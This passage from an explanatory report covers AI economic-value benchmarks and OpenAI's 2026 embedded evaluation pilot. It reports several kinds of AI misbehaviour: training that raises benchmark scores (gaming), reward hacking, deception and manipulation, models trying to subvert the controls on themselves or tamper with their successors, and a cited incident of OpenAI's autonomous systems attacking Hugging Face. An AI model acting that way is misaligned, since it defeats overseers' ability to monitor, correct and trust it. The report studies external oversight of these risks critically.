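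OpenAI designed GDPval, ran the comparisons and published the results for its own and competitors' models. At launch, it reported that a competitor's model came first. Outsiders can run the public tasks themselves, but developers can also train models on them. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval score would improve, and it did. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from models learning this kind of task, which would still be useful but might not carry over to messier work.

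### Do better scores mean more use?

In *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's economists have since linked larger GDPval gains to faster growth in businesses' use of the company's most capable models. They compared 19 kinds of department and found a correlation of 0.34 between GPT-5.6's gains on relevant tasks and the growth in use, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

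This is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only 19 departments, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers concluded that benchmarks leave out some of what influences use.

Other critics think GDPval covers the wrong work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. They argue that many tasks already don't justify paying for the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on the benchmark in November 2026.

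They have a competing product to promote, but GDPx is probably better for tracking the most advanced models. Their objection is weaker as a criticism of GDPval's original purpose, because someone who wants to know how AI might affect ordinary office work needs a test that includes clerks and property managers.

### The Remote Labor Index

A month after OpenAI announced GDPval, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published much less impressive results. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 whole projects, most of which they had bought from freelancers. The projects included designing a building, making a video game and producing an animation.

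Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although it had won 39.0% of its GDPval comparisons, not counting ties.

Remote Labor Index projects are much harder for AI than GDPval's tasks. They take people a median of 11.5 hours, more than twice as long as GDPval's public tasks, and win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer. The pass mark explains little of the difference in scores, because an agent passes a Remote Labor Index project if its work is at least as good as the human's.

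The projects also involve more design, audio, video and 3D work than GDPval, where many deliverables are documents, slides and spreadsheets. The agents often could not check what they had made. Some submitted eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, or drew a house whose design was inconsistent from one angle to the next. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the deliverables to be of poor quality and 35.7% incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted files.

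The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, far more than GDPval's graders did. This does not necessarily make them better judges, because it is easy to agree when almost every project fails. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents improved.

Evaluators also compared the agents' deliverables with each other, and Mazeika and colleagues found that newer models generally ranked above older ones. The index could therefore show progress even though the agents failed almost every project. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the October 2025 scores don't describe current agents.

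Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expected progress on them to accompany gains in real usefulness. But they argued that even high scores would not mean AI could take over digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, so an agent that passed every project might still be a poor tutor or project manager.

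## What is her role now, and what does she say about measuring AI?

Patwardhan leads OpenAI's frontier evals team, which builds tests to measure and forecast the progress of the company's most capable models. OpenAI gave her that title in June 2026. Summaries of her talks list her on the reinforcement learning team in October 2025 and on the alignment team in June 2026. OpenAI's description is more reliable, especially for June, when the two conflict.

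The three labels may describe related work. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and a test with a reliable grader can supply the reward. Alignment researchers, who try to make models act as their developers intend, also need tests of how models behave. Someone who builds evaluations could work with both teams without belonging to either, though this is a guess.

There is no public sign that she has changed jobs since June. Mia Glaese, who took charge of the safety teams in July, was already familiar with OpenAI's evaluation work. In an interview published by Web Directions as *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Glaese and Olivia Watkins, of the frontier evals team, discussed why OpenAI had given up on that benchmark.

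Patwardhan's 2026 publications include the ICLR versions of the GDPval and emergent misalignment papers.

### Why models are easy to underestimate

Patwardhan was a guest on the OpenAI Podcast on 16 June 2026. She and the host, Andrew Mayne, discussed why she had underestimated models, what reasoning models changed, how benchmarks saturate or get gamed, and the gap between what models can do and what people measure or use. In October 2025 she had given a talk to developers called "Evals in Action". Her papers are the strongest evidence of her views on these subjects, although each presents the views of a whole team.

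In July 2025, Patwardhan posted about her surprise at how ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer, had done on investment banking tasks. By then she had spent almost two years measuring OpenAI's models. If their results could still surprise her, most people's impressions of what a model can do are probably unreliable.

Her papers suggest that people underestimate models partly because a poor scaffold can hide a skill, as it did for GPT-4o on MLE-bench. Typing a single request into a chat window is much closer to using a poor scaffold than to using one built for the task.

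Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make this harder. Their scores can rise with more thinking time, as they did on GDPval, so a score means little unless the tester also reports how much thinking the model was allowed.

Long tasks also slow testing down. Palazzolo reported in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* that researchers at a machine-learning conference had complained that when a model can work for hours or days, measuring its performance can take as long. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said there that models would soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely". More computers would let a tester run more tasks at once, but the results of a three-week task would still take three weeks. Such waits are awkward for OpenAI, whose chief research officer has told staff that release cycles are getting shorter.

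### Saturation and gaming

A benchmark can become saturated because models have mastered its tasks, because the remaining tasks are faulty, as many were in SWE-bench Verified, or because graders disagree, as they do on GDPval. A score of 85% could therefore be close to the best possible result on one test but leave much room for improvement on another.

Saturation is also a sign of progress, and testers can respond by writing harder tests. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, the organization's benchmark builders argued that saturation is less alarming than it seems and described two of their newer tests. MirrorCode, which they developed with the evaluation group METR, consists of long coding tasks, and FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved math problems.

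Unsolved problems have the advantage that no model can have memorised the answers. But they are a poor measure of ordinary ability, because a model that solves none of them might be useless or excellent at mathematics.

Gaming is harder to fix than saturation. OpenAI found that training can raise a GDPval score, and a developer could also train a model to score higher on any harder test that replaced it.

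Patwardhan's benchmarks have moved towards realistic work, from fixing bugs to replicating research papers to producing the deliverables of 44 occupations. The interactive tasks planned for GDPval would continue this trend, and they seem the right priority because harder questions of the same kind would not have revealed GPT-5's trouble with missing context.

### Can a company set its own exams?

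A more basic objection, however good the tests are, is that OpenAI sells the models Patwardhan's team measures. It therefore has an interest in which tests exist, how they are run and which results come out. Without falsifying anything, a company can put more effort into finding the best setup for its own model, count ties when that makes a better headline, or drop a benchmark when its models stop improving on it. Each choice may have a good technical justification, but outsiders would still see a selection that flatters the company.

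The incentive is stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities. A high score on GDPval helps sell a model, while a high score on a biology or cybersecurity evaluation can require the company to add safeguards or delay a release. Staff who want to ship the model have a reason to accept a low score without asking whether the tester tried hard enough.

OpenAI partly concedes the point, writing that outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation". Patwardhan's record also suggests that the company wanted more than an advertisement, since it ranked a competitor first on GDPval and published a calculation of how much time people lose by checking a model's work.

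But realistic tests don't remove the conflict of interest. They may make OpenAI's results harder to check, because hiring professionals to grade thousands of deliverables costs far more than marking an exam. Outsiders can rerun the public part of GDPval if they have the money. They can't test a model that OpenAI uses only internally, or see which results it chose not to publish, unless the company gives them access.

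### The assessors OpenAI let in

The safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had usually tested models too late, often examining only the final version shortly before its public release. By then the company might have been using the model internally for some time, and a misaligned model could already have caused harm there or tampered with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can judge those by questioning the model.

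Apollo cited an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The problem arose well before the final version, so a test at the end could not have caught it. Apollo concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees.

Sam Altman promised something close to that in September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send in staff: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

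Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the job closest to Patwardhan's field because it will assess OpenAI's own evaluations. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December. They will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). They can read transcripts of earlier tests and some models' unedited reasoning, and use some of their own tests for comparison.

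Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise from internal use. The public won't see the unredacted findings, but they will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company.

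Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, as it explained in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

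METR's task is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI also mentions a preliminary agreement for METR to assess the company's monitoring, in a description that *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, is the least convincing as an independent check. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, but he welcomed the extra help. He also noted a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

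### How independent are they?

Critics mostly accept that OpenAI chose capable assessors, but they complain that Altman promised "employee-like access" and the company delivered less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

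If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee with doubts about a test would have to raise them with OpenAI's knowledge, which will probably deter the people assessors most need to hear from.

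OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more two months earlier. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. It didn't mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

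The best feature of the agreements is that assessors can describe the restrictions placed on them. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and explain how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable. Readers will at least be able to tell whether assessors found no problems or lacked the access to check for them.

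These first agreements cover alignment and safeguards, so they address the objection for only part of OpenAI's testing. They don't cover the choice of capability benchmarks such as GDPval. The main outside checks on that choice are still rival tests and independent firms such as Artificial Analysis. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment of the alignment tests in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details.
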